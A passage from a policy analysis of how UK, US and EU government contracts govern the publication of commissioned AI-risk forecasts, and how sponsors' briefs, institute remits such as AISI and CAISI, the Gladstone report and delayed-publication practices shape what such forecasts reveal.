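A department usually wants more control over a forecast it buys than over research it funds. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, publishes a Model Services Contract for large and complex purchases. The template is much too elaborate for a job as small as DSIT's £66,201 forecasting contract, but it shows what government lawyers treat as a normal starting point.

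The model contract differs most sharply from the Alignment Project grant agreement in its publicity clause. The grant agreement requires recipients to mention DSIT, but a supplier under the model contract needs the department's written consent before it makes press announcements or publicises the contract or its contents.

Who owns new material depends on which version of the contract the department chooses. The department may own it and license it to the supplier, or the supplier may own it and license it to the department. If the department owns a forecast, the supplier should check whether its licence allows publication. A licence to use the forecast only for carrying out the contract wouldn't allow it.

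If instead the supplier owns the forecast, it might try to avoid the publicity clause by publishing the probability without mentioning the government. It would still have to comply with the confidentiality clause. Readers would not learn that a department had paid for the work, so they could not ask whether the department had influenced the question. Strict publicity clauses may therefore make some published forecasts harder to judge.

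### American civilian contracts

Most civilian agencies in the United States buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose *Subpart 27.4* has detailed rules on who may release a contractor's work. Under these rules, a written forecast counts as "data", which means recorded information in any form. Most of the subpart does not apply to the Defense Department.

The general clause, 52.227-14, gives the government unlimited rights in data that the contractor first produces under the contract, so the agency can release a forecast whenever it likes. The contractor can normally publish it too, because the agency must expressly state any restriction in the contract.

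Permission to claim copyright is separate from permission to publish, though readers of the clause can confuse them. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a contractor may claim copyright in scientific and technical articles without prior approval if they appear in journals, conference proceedings or similar works. To claim it in other works, the contractor generally needs written permission from the contracting officer, the official who makes and manages the contract for the agency. If the officer refuses, the contractor can still put its forecast online but can't claim copyright in the text.

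Contracting officers should generally agree to a copyright claim that would help the data circulate properly. They can refuse on several grounds, though, two of which could easily apply to a forecast: the agency wanted the data mainly for its own use, or the report represents the agency's official views.

The other main clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.227-17 Rights in Data-Special Works* (2007), requires a contractor to get the contracting officer's written permission before releasing, distributing or publishing any data it first produced under the contract, or authorising anyone else to do so. The agency keeps unlimited rights, so it can publish the data whenever it wants.

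The codified rules reserve this clause for "special works", mainly data that an agency wants for its own use or whose distribution it has a specific need to limit. One of the regulation's examples is the compilation of reports, studies or surveys "that do not involve research, development, or experimental work". A forecast's status can therefore depend on whether it counts as research.

There are reasonable arguments for treating a commissioned forecast as research and for treating it as a special work. A supplier that builds a statistical model, tests it on past data and extends a trend to 2028 has a good claim to be doing research, and a better one than a supplier that summarises existing papers and adds a probability at the end. An expert survey is harder to classify, because the list of special works includes "surveys" but a well-designed survey is a research method. An agency may not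 need to win this argument, since it can also justify the clause by showing a specific need to limit distribution.

Another example in the regulation is data whose early release could prejudice an agency's regulatory or enforcement work, unless the data are the results of a contractor's research. Suppose an agency planned to regulate any AI system that could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and had commissioned a compilation of estimates of when such systems would appear. A company that saw the estimates might rush its product to market before the rule was issued. The agency would have a legitimate reason to withhold them, but that reason would weaken once it had announced the rule. The regulation allows for this by letting a contract include time limits on the contractor's release of the data.

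Universities have much stronger protection. When an agency hires a university or college to do basic or applied research, the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids the agency to restrict the reporting of unclassified results, unless a federal statute provides otherwise. An independent research nonprofit doesn't get this protection, even if its forecasters use the same methods and some of them also teach at a university. An agency could therefore give a public forecast firmer legal protection by hiring a university, or keep control over publication by hiring a consultancy.

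In April 2025 President Trump ordered a simplification of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The new version of its part on patents, data and copyrights appeared on 11 September 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). The law firm Wiley explains in *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* that agencies are adopting the new text before the formal rulemaking. They do so through "class deviations", decisions to depart from the codified rules for a whole group of contracts.

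*FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 27* (Manning, 2026) made this change for the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency. The wording of both data clauses stays the same, but the rules no longer require contracting officers to use the special-works clause for special works. Officers must instead make sure each contract specifically addresses the government's rights, and they may negotiate the terms. PilieroMazza, a law firm that advises government contractors, reads the change the same way.

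This gives a forecaster more room to bargain. It can now ask to publish its probabilities after, say, six months, without having to persuade the officer to depart from a prescribed clause. The agency can also ask for a complete ban on publication. Outsiders can no longer make a good guess at the publication terms from the type of work, so they have to see the contract.

### American defence contracts

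The Defense Department adds its own rules in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). DFARS clause *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016) bars a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about any part of the contract, or about a related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. On its face, this covers the forecast, the question, the method and the fact that the department requested a forecast.

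There are three exceptions:

- The contracting officer has given written approval in advance.
- The information was already public.
- The information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

To get approval, the contractor must identify the specific information, the medium and the purpose, and must apply at least ten business days before the proposed release. The clause doesn't set a deadline for the officer's reply, and the contractor can't treat the lack of a reply as approval. A forecast about the next three months could be out of date before the officer replies. A subcontractor must apply through the main contractor, so a small forecasting group working under a large defence company depends on that company to pass on its request.

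The fundamental-research exception comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, a 1985 presidential directive. The directive describes fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. It excludes product development and other work that organisations ordinarily keep private for commercial or security reasons. When the Department of Defense (2013) revised the clause to cover fundamental research, it separated the revision from a broader proposal on safeguarding information, because releasing research and protecting secrets are different problems.

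The exception applies only if the department, the contractor and the people doing the research scoped and negotiated the project as fundamental research, and the officer put that decision in writing. The contractor should ask for the decision before the work starts, because an officer who has already seen an alarming result may be much less willing to make it.

The project also can't involve any "covered defense information". The version of the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* that took effect in February 2026 defines this as certain unclassified information that law or government policy requires people to protect. It includes controlled technical information with a military or space application, and the department's examples of technical information include studies and analyses. A forecast of progress on public mathematics tests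 could probably qualify for the exception, but a forecast that uses the department's data to predict when AI will be able to guide a particular weapon probably could not.

The department is rewriting its supplement as well. Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) describes revised parts that took effect on 1 February 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. It isn't clear whether the rewrite changed which contracts must include the disclosure clause. A supplier therefore can't tell from the codified rules whether its contract includes the clause, and needs to check the contract itself.

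### European Commission contracts

The European Commission's standard service contract gives the European Union ownership of the results and the intellectual property rights in them, so a contractor needs the Commission's permission to publish a forecast unless the contract's special conditions grant that right. The Alignment Project agreement instead leaves ownership with the researcher and gives the government a licence.

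A contract may restrict a contractor from publishing even a bare number such as "30 per cent", although copyright generally protects only the text of a report. The contractor has agreed to terms that treat the outcomes of the work as results, whatever form they take. Publishing the number anyway would risk a dispute over breach of contract and the loss of future work from the same sponsor.

The confidentiality clause is narrower than the ownership clause. It covers information about the contract that either side has identified in writing as confidential, which neither may disclose to outsiders without the other's written agreement. If the Commission never identified the forecast as confidential, this clause might not prevent publication, but the contractor would still have to deal with the Union's ownership.

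When a contractor uses the results, the standard conditions normally require it to state that it produced them under a contract with the Union, and that the opinions are its own and not the Commission's official position. This statement shows readers who paid for a forecast and lets the Commission allow publication without appearing to endorse the probability.

The Commission's tender for AI safety work also requires new evaluation tools to be private to the Commission. The requirement covers tests, not forecasts, but a supplier would have to describe a private test to publish a scoreable forecast about it. Publishing a forecast about a public test would be easier, even if the private test measured the danger better.

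Apart from any contract, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It specifically protects trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, and public and national security. A company that helps the Commission to evaluate AI models would have this duty too.

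The article protects information that people obtain while carrying out their tasks under the Act, so it would do little to restrict a contractor that relied only on published papers. But if the contractor had learned from a developer's confidential files that a new model was nearly ready, the Commission's consent to publish a forecast might not be enough. The secret would belong to the developer, and the Commission can't waive a protection that the law gives someone else. The contractor would also need the developer's agreement, or would have to leave out whatever revealed the secret.

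### Who must agree to publish a 30 per cent forecast

Suppose a research nonprofit has produced this forecast for a government sponsor: "There is a 30 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2028, a publicly available AI model will break into a specified test network without human help." The nonprofit used only public evidence, and nothing in the work is classified. It wants to publish the forecast and the resolution criteria on its website.

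| Terms | Who must agree | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT's Alignment Project grant | Nobody, under the standard text, though DSIT advises recipients to check first | A condition in the grant letter, or use of DSIT's private information |
| UK Model Services Contract | The department, if it owns the forecast or if the website would publicise the contract | A right to publish in the signed contract |
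| US general data clause (52.227-14) | Nobody | An express restriction in the contract |
| US special-works clause (52.227-17) | The contracting officer, in writing | A right to publish in the contract, perhaps after a delay |
| US defence disclosure clause (252.204-7000) | The contracting officer, in writing | A written decision that the project is fundamental research |
| European Commission service contract | The Commission | A right to publish in the special conditions, or use of information that Article 78 protects |

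A university that produced the same forecast under a research contract with an American civilian agency could publish it without permission, unless a federal statute said otherwise. Under the Defense Department's clause, the university would need permission like any other contractor, unless the contracting officer had already accepted the project as fundamental research.

In a variation on this case, the nonprofit had already published a forecast of 10 per cent when the sponsor showed it the results of a confidential test of an unreleased model. The nonprofit raised its forecast to 30 per cent solely because of those results. It proposes to publish only the new number, without mentioning the test.

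The new number can still reveal something about the test. Odds are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The nonprofit's odds rose from 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9, to 0.30/0.70, or 3 to 7. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

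strength of evidence = (3/7) ÷ (1/9) = 27/7 ≈ 3.9

A reader who knew that the test was the only new evidence could infer that the nonprofit thought the test result almost four times as likely if the capability arrives by the deadline as if it doesn't. The reader would then know that the model had done worryingly well, though not its score. A rival company or a hostile government might find that useful.

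In this case the nonprofit would be wise to get consent under every set of terms in the table, even the DSIT grant and the American general clause, which required no one's agreement before. Under the DSIT grant, the sponsor could argue that the 30 per cent was confidential because the nonprofit had derived it from the test. Under a Commission contract, the developer might have to agree too. If the nonprofit had never published the 10 per cent, or if several other pieces of evidence had arrived in the meantime, readers could infer much less and the sponsor would have a weaker reason to refuse.

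The nonprofit could protect itself by recording a forecast before each confidential briefing, so that it had a version that used none of the sponsor's confidential information. Under the DSIT agreement it could publish that version freely, but under a clause that requires consent for all results it would still have to ask. After the briefing, the nonprofit no longer believes in 10 per cent, so publishing that figure as its current view would mislead people. It would have to date the forecast and say that its view might since have changed, which careful readers would take as a hint that it had.

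## How the sponsor's brief shapes the findings

A supplier with full rights to publish can still produce findings that suit its sponsor, because the sponsor usually chooses the questions. The sponsor's brief sets out what the supplier should study and what form the answer should take. A government that would rather not receive a probability can leave it out of the brief, which avoids any need to alter the number later.

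Framing is the sponsor's choice of the questions, the scope and the form of the answers. Interference begins when the sponsor changes a finding the supplier has already reached, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### Four points where politics can enter

The sponsor's most basic choice is which questions to ask. Suppose a government is considering a licence requirement for the largest AI models. It could ask forecasters, "How much AI investment will the country lose by the end of 2028 if the rule passes?" or "How much will the rule reduce the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by the end of 2028?" Forecasters can answer either question honestly, but a minister who asks only one of them can't weigh the lost investment against the reduced risk.

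The period the brief asks about also affects the findings. If the chance of a major attack is a steady 3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one attack over ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. A sponsor that wants a reassuring figure can ask about the next year instead of the next ten.

The brief also determines which risks a forecast covers. "What is the chance that someone will use AI to kill more than 1,000 people in one incident by the end of 2030?" covers only deliberate misuse. "What is the chance that AI will cause more than 1,000 deaths in one incident by the end of 2030?" also covers accidents and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Forecasters who put the misuse risk at 2 per cent and all the other risks together at 3 per cent, and who treat the two as independent, would answer 2 per cent to the narrow question and 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9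 per cent, to the broad one. A newspaper that reported the 2 per cent as the risk of mass deaths from AI would understate these forecasters' estimate by more than half.

A sponsor can also decide not to ask for a number. A sponsor who asks "How might AI help attackers to cause a blackout?" is asking for a scenario, while one who asks "What is the probability that an AI-assisted attack will cut off power to a million homes before 2030?" is asking for a forecast that somebody can score. The scenario may be more useful to an emergency planner deciding what to rehearse. It is also safer for a minister, because MPs can't ask her why she ignored a 15 per cent risk if nobody gave her the figure. Leaving out the number can exaggerate a danger as easily as hide it, since a vivid account of a blackout may persuade readers that one is far more likely than its authors think.

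Finally, the wording of the summary matters because it is all that many officials will read. Suppose the full report gives a 10 per cent chance that a developer will lose control of an AI system by 2035. If the summary is built around the question "Is loss of control likely by 2035?", the answer is no, but many readers would answer yes if the question were "Is there a serious chance of loss of control by 2035?" The writer has even more freedom when forecasters disagree. If their estimates range from 1 to 40 per cent with a median of 10, the summary can accurately say either "as high as 40 per cent" or "as low as 1 per cent". Printing the median and the range beside the words limits this freedom. It also helps to decide in advance who has the final say over the text, as the International AI Safety Report does in its editorial rules.

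### What the renamed institutes would study

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 and published statements of what the institutes would now do. Because these statements concern scope, they affect every forecast or evaluation the institutes carry out or buy.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published that day, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

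Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Critics disagreed. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who said that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope and risked neglecting harms it had previously promised to tackle through the institute. If he is right about the earlier promise, the announcement narrowed the institute's remit, even if its scientists carried on with the same experiments.

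The AI Security Institute's remit still covers the danger that AI systems will escape human control, even though that danger doesn't need a criminal or an enemy state. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute still lists alignment, the control of misaligned systems, and AI's influence on people's views among its research areas. The British change was therefore narrower than the new name suggests, and bias is the topic most clearly dropped.

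The remit also affects outside researchers. The institute's Challenge Fund makes grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Proposals should fit AISI's remit, though the fund also welcomes other topics relevant to safe and secure AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, shortlisted applicants refine the full proposal with their research sponsor, typically for two weeks, before AISI decides whether to fund it. This probably improves many proposals, but it may also lead a researcher who hopes to forecast discrimination by AI hiring tools to change the subject or never apply, and no contract or award notice would show that this had happened.

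In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists among the centre's tasks security evaluations and assessments of rival states' systems, both still in its remit, as well as looking for backdoors in foreign models and assessing international competition. The centre would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

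Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relays the view that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competition. The task list partly supports both views. The institute still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also has to help American companies win, which gives it a reason to prefer questions about Chinese models to awkward questions about American ones.

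Under the American statement, CAISI's national-security evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". For forecasting, "demonstrable" may be the most important word. An evaluator can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws today, but a forecaster can only give reasons and a probability for the claim that models will evade their developers' controls in 2029. A focus on demonstrable risks therefore favours evaluations over forecasts and familiar dangers over new ones. This keeps the centre from chasing speculation, but the centre will also tend to learn about new kinds of danger late.

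### NIST's instructions to its partners

More than 280 outside organisations worked with the US institute as a consortium, under cooperative research agreements. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that NIST, the institute's parent body, sent members a revised agreement in early March 2025 and instructed scientists to remove all references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. A month later, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the President's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

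These are journalists' accounts, and quoting the agreement exactly would require the agreement itself. Readers can partly check the accounts against NIST's published list of the expertise it wants from consortium members. The version updated on 20 October 2026 includes governance, security vulnerabilities, testing methods and economic analysis, but not safety, responsible AI or fairness. It doesn't include ideological bias either. The list is consistent with the reported removal of the three terms, but it can't confirm what NIST sent out 19 months earlier, and it doesn't show that NIST told anyone to change a result. It also suggests a milder reading, in which NIST stopped asking for certain skills but did not edit individual scientists' aims.

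In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that use or build AI, according to Brookings. On 23 July, President Trump signed an order barring agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, which the order defines as including diversity, equity and inclusion, Michigan Public (2025) reported. A research group that wanted federal work could guess from these measures which risks to leave out of a proposal, without any official telling it to.

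However, changing the vocabulary doesn't always mean dropping the subject. When NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, it announced six task groups. One will look for solutions to misinformation, with a view to using language models in intelligence analysis. Another restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, so NIST has abandoned less than the missing words suggest.

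The latest change of vocabulary could cause trouble for forecasters in particular. NIST's list now asks for skills in "Super Intelligence Metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement) because an executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" in official documents. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence, and asks officials to work on a new definition within 60 days. Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Suppose a forecaster is asked, "Will an American company sell super intelligence by the end of 2027?" The answer is already yes under the order's definition, but a forecaster using the researchers' definition might say 5 per cent or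 50. Readers couldn't interpret either number without knowing which definition applied.

### The Gladstone report

The best-known American commission of this kind is a report on AI risk that the State Department bought from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm. TIME, citing public records, says the contract was worth $250,000 and the report was commissioned in November 2022. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces a passage in which Gladstone gives the date as October 2022. The two sides may have agreed on the work in one month and recorded the contract in the next. The report is dated 26 February 2024, and Gladstone released it publicly on 11 March.

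Gladstone describes the commission as an assessment of "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI". A supplier could fulfil that brief without examining AI's benefits or its effects on jobs.

Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people over more than a year, including executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity researchers, experts on weapons of mass destruction and national security officials, according to Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. These people know a great deal that isn't in published papers, but many of them are also paid to think about threats. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes the interviews as asking which risks keep people up at night. If Gladstone put the question in similar terms, it would have collected a good list of fears but a poor measure of how likely they are, because people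 can worry a lot about a risk they put at 1 per cent.

The headlines came from Gladstone's worst case, in which advanced AI would become "an extinction-level threat to the human species". This warning has no probability or date, so nobody can score it. Even if no such catastrophe ever happens, that wouldn't prove the warning wrong, because a worst case needn't occur.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, as they called the report, also set out a plan of action. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) quotes its four stages:

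- interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI
- basic regulatory oversight, and more capacity within government
- a domestic legal regime under a new regulatory agency
- an extension of that regime to other countries.

The paper weighs the trade-offs in terms of "AI breakout timelines", meaning the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the current state of the art. This quantity is more useful than a worst case, but it depends on the assumptions that experts vetted for it, and it measures how fast a rival could catch up, not how likely a disaster is.

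TIME also reports a recommendation that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), possibly with jail sentences for offenders. Many researchers publish weights to let others inspect and adapt their models, and a ban would have hurt people whose work the report's readers might value. No forecast could settle whether a ban's benefits would justify that harm, so a reader could accept all of Gladstone's estimates and still reject the plan.

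The report opens with a disclaimer that it was "produced for review by the United States Department of State", that its authors are responsible for its contents, and that their views do not reflect those of the department or the government. The disclaimer let the department receive a radical plan without adopting it. It was less effective with the public, because news outlets mentioned the government's role in their headlines. CNN called the report "State Dept.-commissioned" in its headline, and The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans* relays that a department spokesperson confirmed the commission to CNN. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought the warning was official.

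Some of the criticism was about tone. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". TIME pointed out that Gladstone runs technical briefings on AI for government employees, and that parts of its plan recommend that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Officials did need to learn about AI, so Gladstone's interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong. But it shows that the firm writing a report can skew it, as well as the sponsor, and readers won't learn what that firm sells from a disclaimer about whose views the report contains.

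### When a narrow brief is fair

The case for a narrow brief is that sponsors buy forecasts to make decisions. A home office deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs a forecast of AI-assisted fraud, and a survey of everything AI might do would waste its money. Narrow questions are also easier to answer well. DSIT paid Rethink Priorities £66,201 for its forecasting contract, and for that sum a small team could study ten questions properly but not a hundred.

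Kyle made a version of this argument in his letter to Onwurah. He wrote that AISI would leave bias alone because his department was already dealing with it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. That division of labour is reasonable, and better than most because he named the programmes. But the Fairness Innovation Challenge, as Kyle describes it, supports the development of solutions to bias, which it can do very well without estimating how many people will lose a job or a loan to a biased system in 2028. If no other body makes that forecast, the government has assigned work on bias without assigning anyone to predict how much harm it will do.

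A sponsor may fairly leave a risk out of a brief, but readers can't treat the resulting silence as evidence that the risk is low. For example, a reader might start out thinking that a risk is equally likely to be high or low. If the brief covered all major risks, a competent supplier might fail to mention a high risk 10 per cent of the time and a low one 70 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, silence would then reduce the probability that the risk is high from 50 to 12.5 per cent. But if the brief excluded the risk, the supplier would be silent whether it was high or low, so the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

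Readers can misjudge a risk if they go by how many reports are published on it. If an institute publishes findings on bias for two years and then stops because its remit has changed, a chart of its findings will make the problem seem to disappear. Readers may also conclude from a large number of reports on cyberattacks that cyberattacks are the greatest danger. That may be true, but the number of reports mainly reflects what sponsors paid for.

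A sponsor can make up for some of the limits of its brief with little effort. It can open the report with a list of the risks it excluded, with a sentence on why it left each one out and who else is studying it. It can also let the supplier add a few questions, because the sponsor chooses questions that serve the decisions it already expects to make, and the supplier's forecasters may see a decision coming that nobody in the department has thought of.

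### How to tell framing from interference

The original brief, the successive drafts and the reviewers' comments would usually be enough to establish whether a sponsor framed a forecast or interfered with it. For example, a first draft might give a 20 per cent chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a power grid by 2030, while in the published version such an attack is described only as "possible".

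Removing a figure from a forecast counts as framing if the original brief asked for a description without numbers, because the forecasters went beyond their instructions and the sponsor restored the agreed format. One might object to the brief, but the sponsor fixed it before anyone knew the answer. Removing the figure is interference if the brief asked for probabilities and a reviewer wrote, "Please remove the figure, as the minister would have to respond to it." If a reviewer wrote that the forecasters had counted one incident twice, and they then cut their estimate to 12 per cent, the number changed for a good reason. In all three cases, the drafts alone would show only that a number had changed or disappeared, so readers need the reviewers' comments to tell the cases apart.

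The dates on the brief matter too. A sponsor that narrows the scope halfway through a project may have run short of money or disliked an early result. A shortage of money is a less believable explanation if the supplier reported provisional numbers before the new brief arrived, though the sponsor could still support it by showing that it cut other projects' budgets in the same week.

Self-censorship leaves the least evidence. A supplier that hopes for another contract may soften its first draft before any official sees it, and the brief, drafts and comments will then show no sign of pressure. One way to detect this is to have each forecaster record a private probability before drafting starts, then compare those numbers with the published ones. A sponsor could also measure the effect of its own framing by giving each half of the forecasters a different wording of the same question. If the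 two wordings produce forecasts of 8 and 20 per cent, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the difference comes from the wording.

Very few of these documents are public for the cases described here. The State Department was to review Gladstone's report, but the disclaimer doesn't reveal what, if anything, the department's reviewers asked for. Members of NIST's consortium could in principle explain how their instructions changed, but NIST limits what they may say publicly about the consortium to a set statement and asks them to send it drafts of opinion articles for clearance, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026. The agency's unpublished red-teaming report is a different problem because it concerns the release of finished work.

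Both the political left and right have been suspicious of the American institute. In March 2025, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) requested the institute's Biden-era documents containing terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". Such a search would show how often the staff discussed a subject, but not whether a politician had told them to, because an engineer testing a model for bias has to use the word.

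More recently, critics have worried about the centre's ties to the White House. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" to suit the technology industry, but the story gives no example of an altered finding. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, adds that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would give the White House more opportunity to interfere, but it would also bring the centre's evidence closer to decision-makers. To find out which of these happened,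 an outsider would need at least one evaluation as the centre's scientists first wrote it.

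## How finished reports are released, delayed or shelved

Without changing any of a report's findings, a sponsor can withhold it from the public or release it only after the decision it could have informed. After a supplier delivers a forecast, several people usually have to approve it before anyone outside government can read it. Any of them can delay it, for good or bad reasons.

### From delivery to publication

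The first step is usually acceptance, in which an official checks that the report meets the contract, for example that it answers every question and states probabilities in the agreed form. The department then pays the supplier, whether or not the report is ever published.

In a quality review, officials or outside experts check the method, the data and the arithmetic. A reviewer of a forecast might check whether the forecasters counted one trend twice or whether the resolution criteria are ambiguous. *Missing Evidence* (2016), Sir Stephen Sedley's inquiry into the delayed publication of government-commissioned research, found that at Defra, the UK's environment department, this review began only after a project's official finish date. Defra's internal database recorded when each project started and finished but had no field for the intended publication date, so an official could meet every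 deadline in the system while the report remained unpublished.

Security reviewers look for details that would help an attacker or expose a company's secrets, and they can cut a passage or restrict the whole report. But a sensitive subject doesn't always prevent publication. Sedley describes a study of how well organisations had prepared for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. It was published promptly and in full, although some people worried that even the questions would reveal weaknesses. The researchers and officials had met to discuss the questions, the methods and how to explain the findings to the public. A sponsor of forecasts about AI and biological weapons could hold similar discussions.

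Senior officials or ministers then clear the report and decide when to release it. In Britain, advisers in Downing Street also manage a timetable of government announcements known as the Grid. Fiona Fox, head of the Science Media Centre, told Sedley that no report could appear without a slot on it. She recalled a 200-page report on mental health that was delayed because two pages, on links between recession and depression, clashed with a major speech on the economy. A single alarming probability in an AI forecast could similarly easily clash with a speech about AI and growth.

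The last step is to put the report online where people can find it. Officials told Sedley that they struggled to find their own departments' past work. One said that if they didn't know anyone in the relevant area, they would ring a contact in that department or assume the research didn't exist.

Delay harms forecasts more than it harms most other research. Defra took eight months to publish a study of food banks, according to the researchers who wrote it, but the study's description of food banks was still useful when it came out. A six-month forecast delayed that long would come out two months after the forecast period ended, when readers would already know the outcome and might wonder whether the forecasters had known it too.

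### Britain's publication protocol

The main British rule is the publication protocol of Government Social Research, the civil service's profession for social researchers. It requires departments to publish their social research promptly, whether they commission it or do it themselves, and to make clear who is responsible for the release. It also calls for them to publish research protocols and analysis plans in advance. For a forecasting project, such a plan could include the questions and the resolution criteria, so the public could see them before the answers were known.

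The current version dates from December 2021, apart from a change to the glossary in May 2022. *Government* (Glen, 2022), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, gives the time limit as 12 weeks. A department that misses the limit should tell its head of social research and record the reason, which may be practical or legal, such as an election or a coming budget. Heads of profession report on compliance to an internal board and can escalate persistent problems to more senior officials. The question was about the consequences of a breach, but the answer mentions no penalty.

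Whether the protocol covers an AI forecasting contract depends on who commissioned the work and what it is about. The protocol binds departments, including DSIT, which AISI is part of. Agencies and non-departmental public bodies are only encouraged to follow it. One of those bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, bought an analysis of AI chips from Epoch AI.

It is harder to tell whether a forecast's subject makes it social research. A forecast of how many clerical workers will lose their jobs to AI by 2028 probably qualifies, because it concerns people and the economy, but a forecast of a model's score on a cyber test probably doesn't. The protocol's description of its scope mentions neither AI nor forecasting, so a department has to decide for itself. DSIT's contract with Rethink Priorities is for forecasts of "AI developments, outcomes and risks", which could include both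 kinds.

A department might also treat the work as advice rather than research. Sedley found that the Department of Health defined research as studies that met internationally recognised standards, so its publication rules did not apply to consultancy. If Rethink Priorities gave DSIT its probabilities in meetings and memos, DSIT could have classed them as consultancy too.

If the protocol did apply and Rethink Priorities delivered a report when its contract ended on 28 March 2024, twelve weeks later would have been 20 June, two weeks before a general election. The election would have justified a short delay, but not one of more than two years. In that case, there should be either a published report or an internal note explaining its absence.

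The government's 2010 principles on scientific advice still apply to a technical forecast that falls outside the protocol. They favour publication unless there are overriding reasons against it, such as national security, but as Sedley quotes them, they contain no time limit like the protocol's. The UK Government's *Guidance to implement the Concordat to Support Research Integrity within government* also extends beyond social research, but it mainly aims to improve research quality.

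### The Sedley inquiry

Sense about Science, a charity that promotes the use of evidence, set up the inquiry in September 2015 after press reports that ministers had held back awkward studies. Sedley, a former Court of Appeal judge, was one of its trustees. Using figures from 2013, he estimated that the government spent about £2.5 billion a year on research for policy. That sum includes research by civil servants, but the inquiry dealt with work by outsiders, which accounted for an unknown share of the total.

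Sedley and two researchers from the charity took written evidence, held interviews and examined nine cases of alleged delay or censorship. They also sent freedom-of-information requests to 24 ministerial departments and two agencies. They asked for every study that each body had commissioned between July 2013 and July 2015, and how many remained unpublished. The departments' replies show how little many of them knew:

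| Reply | Number of departments |
|---|---|
| Supplied a list of all commissioned research | 4 |
| Pointed to a public database of commissioned research | 4 |
| Pointed to a list of published reports only | 2 |
| Said that finding the information would cost too much | 7 |
| Did not hold the information | 4 |
| Had done or commissioned no research in the period | 3 |

The four departments with public databases were those for environment, health, transport and international development. Transport said it would cost too much to check whether its database was complete, and the Department for Work and Pensions said the same about its list of published reports. This brings the number of departments that cited cost in some form to nine, although the number given in the inquiry's text is ten. The Ministry of Defence's research arm had roughly 1,000 studies running in any one year and said finding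 the details might take 160 working days.

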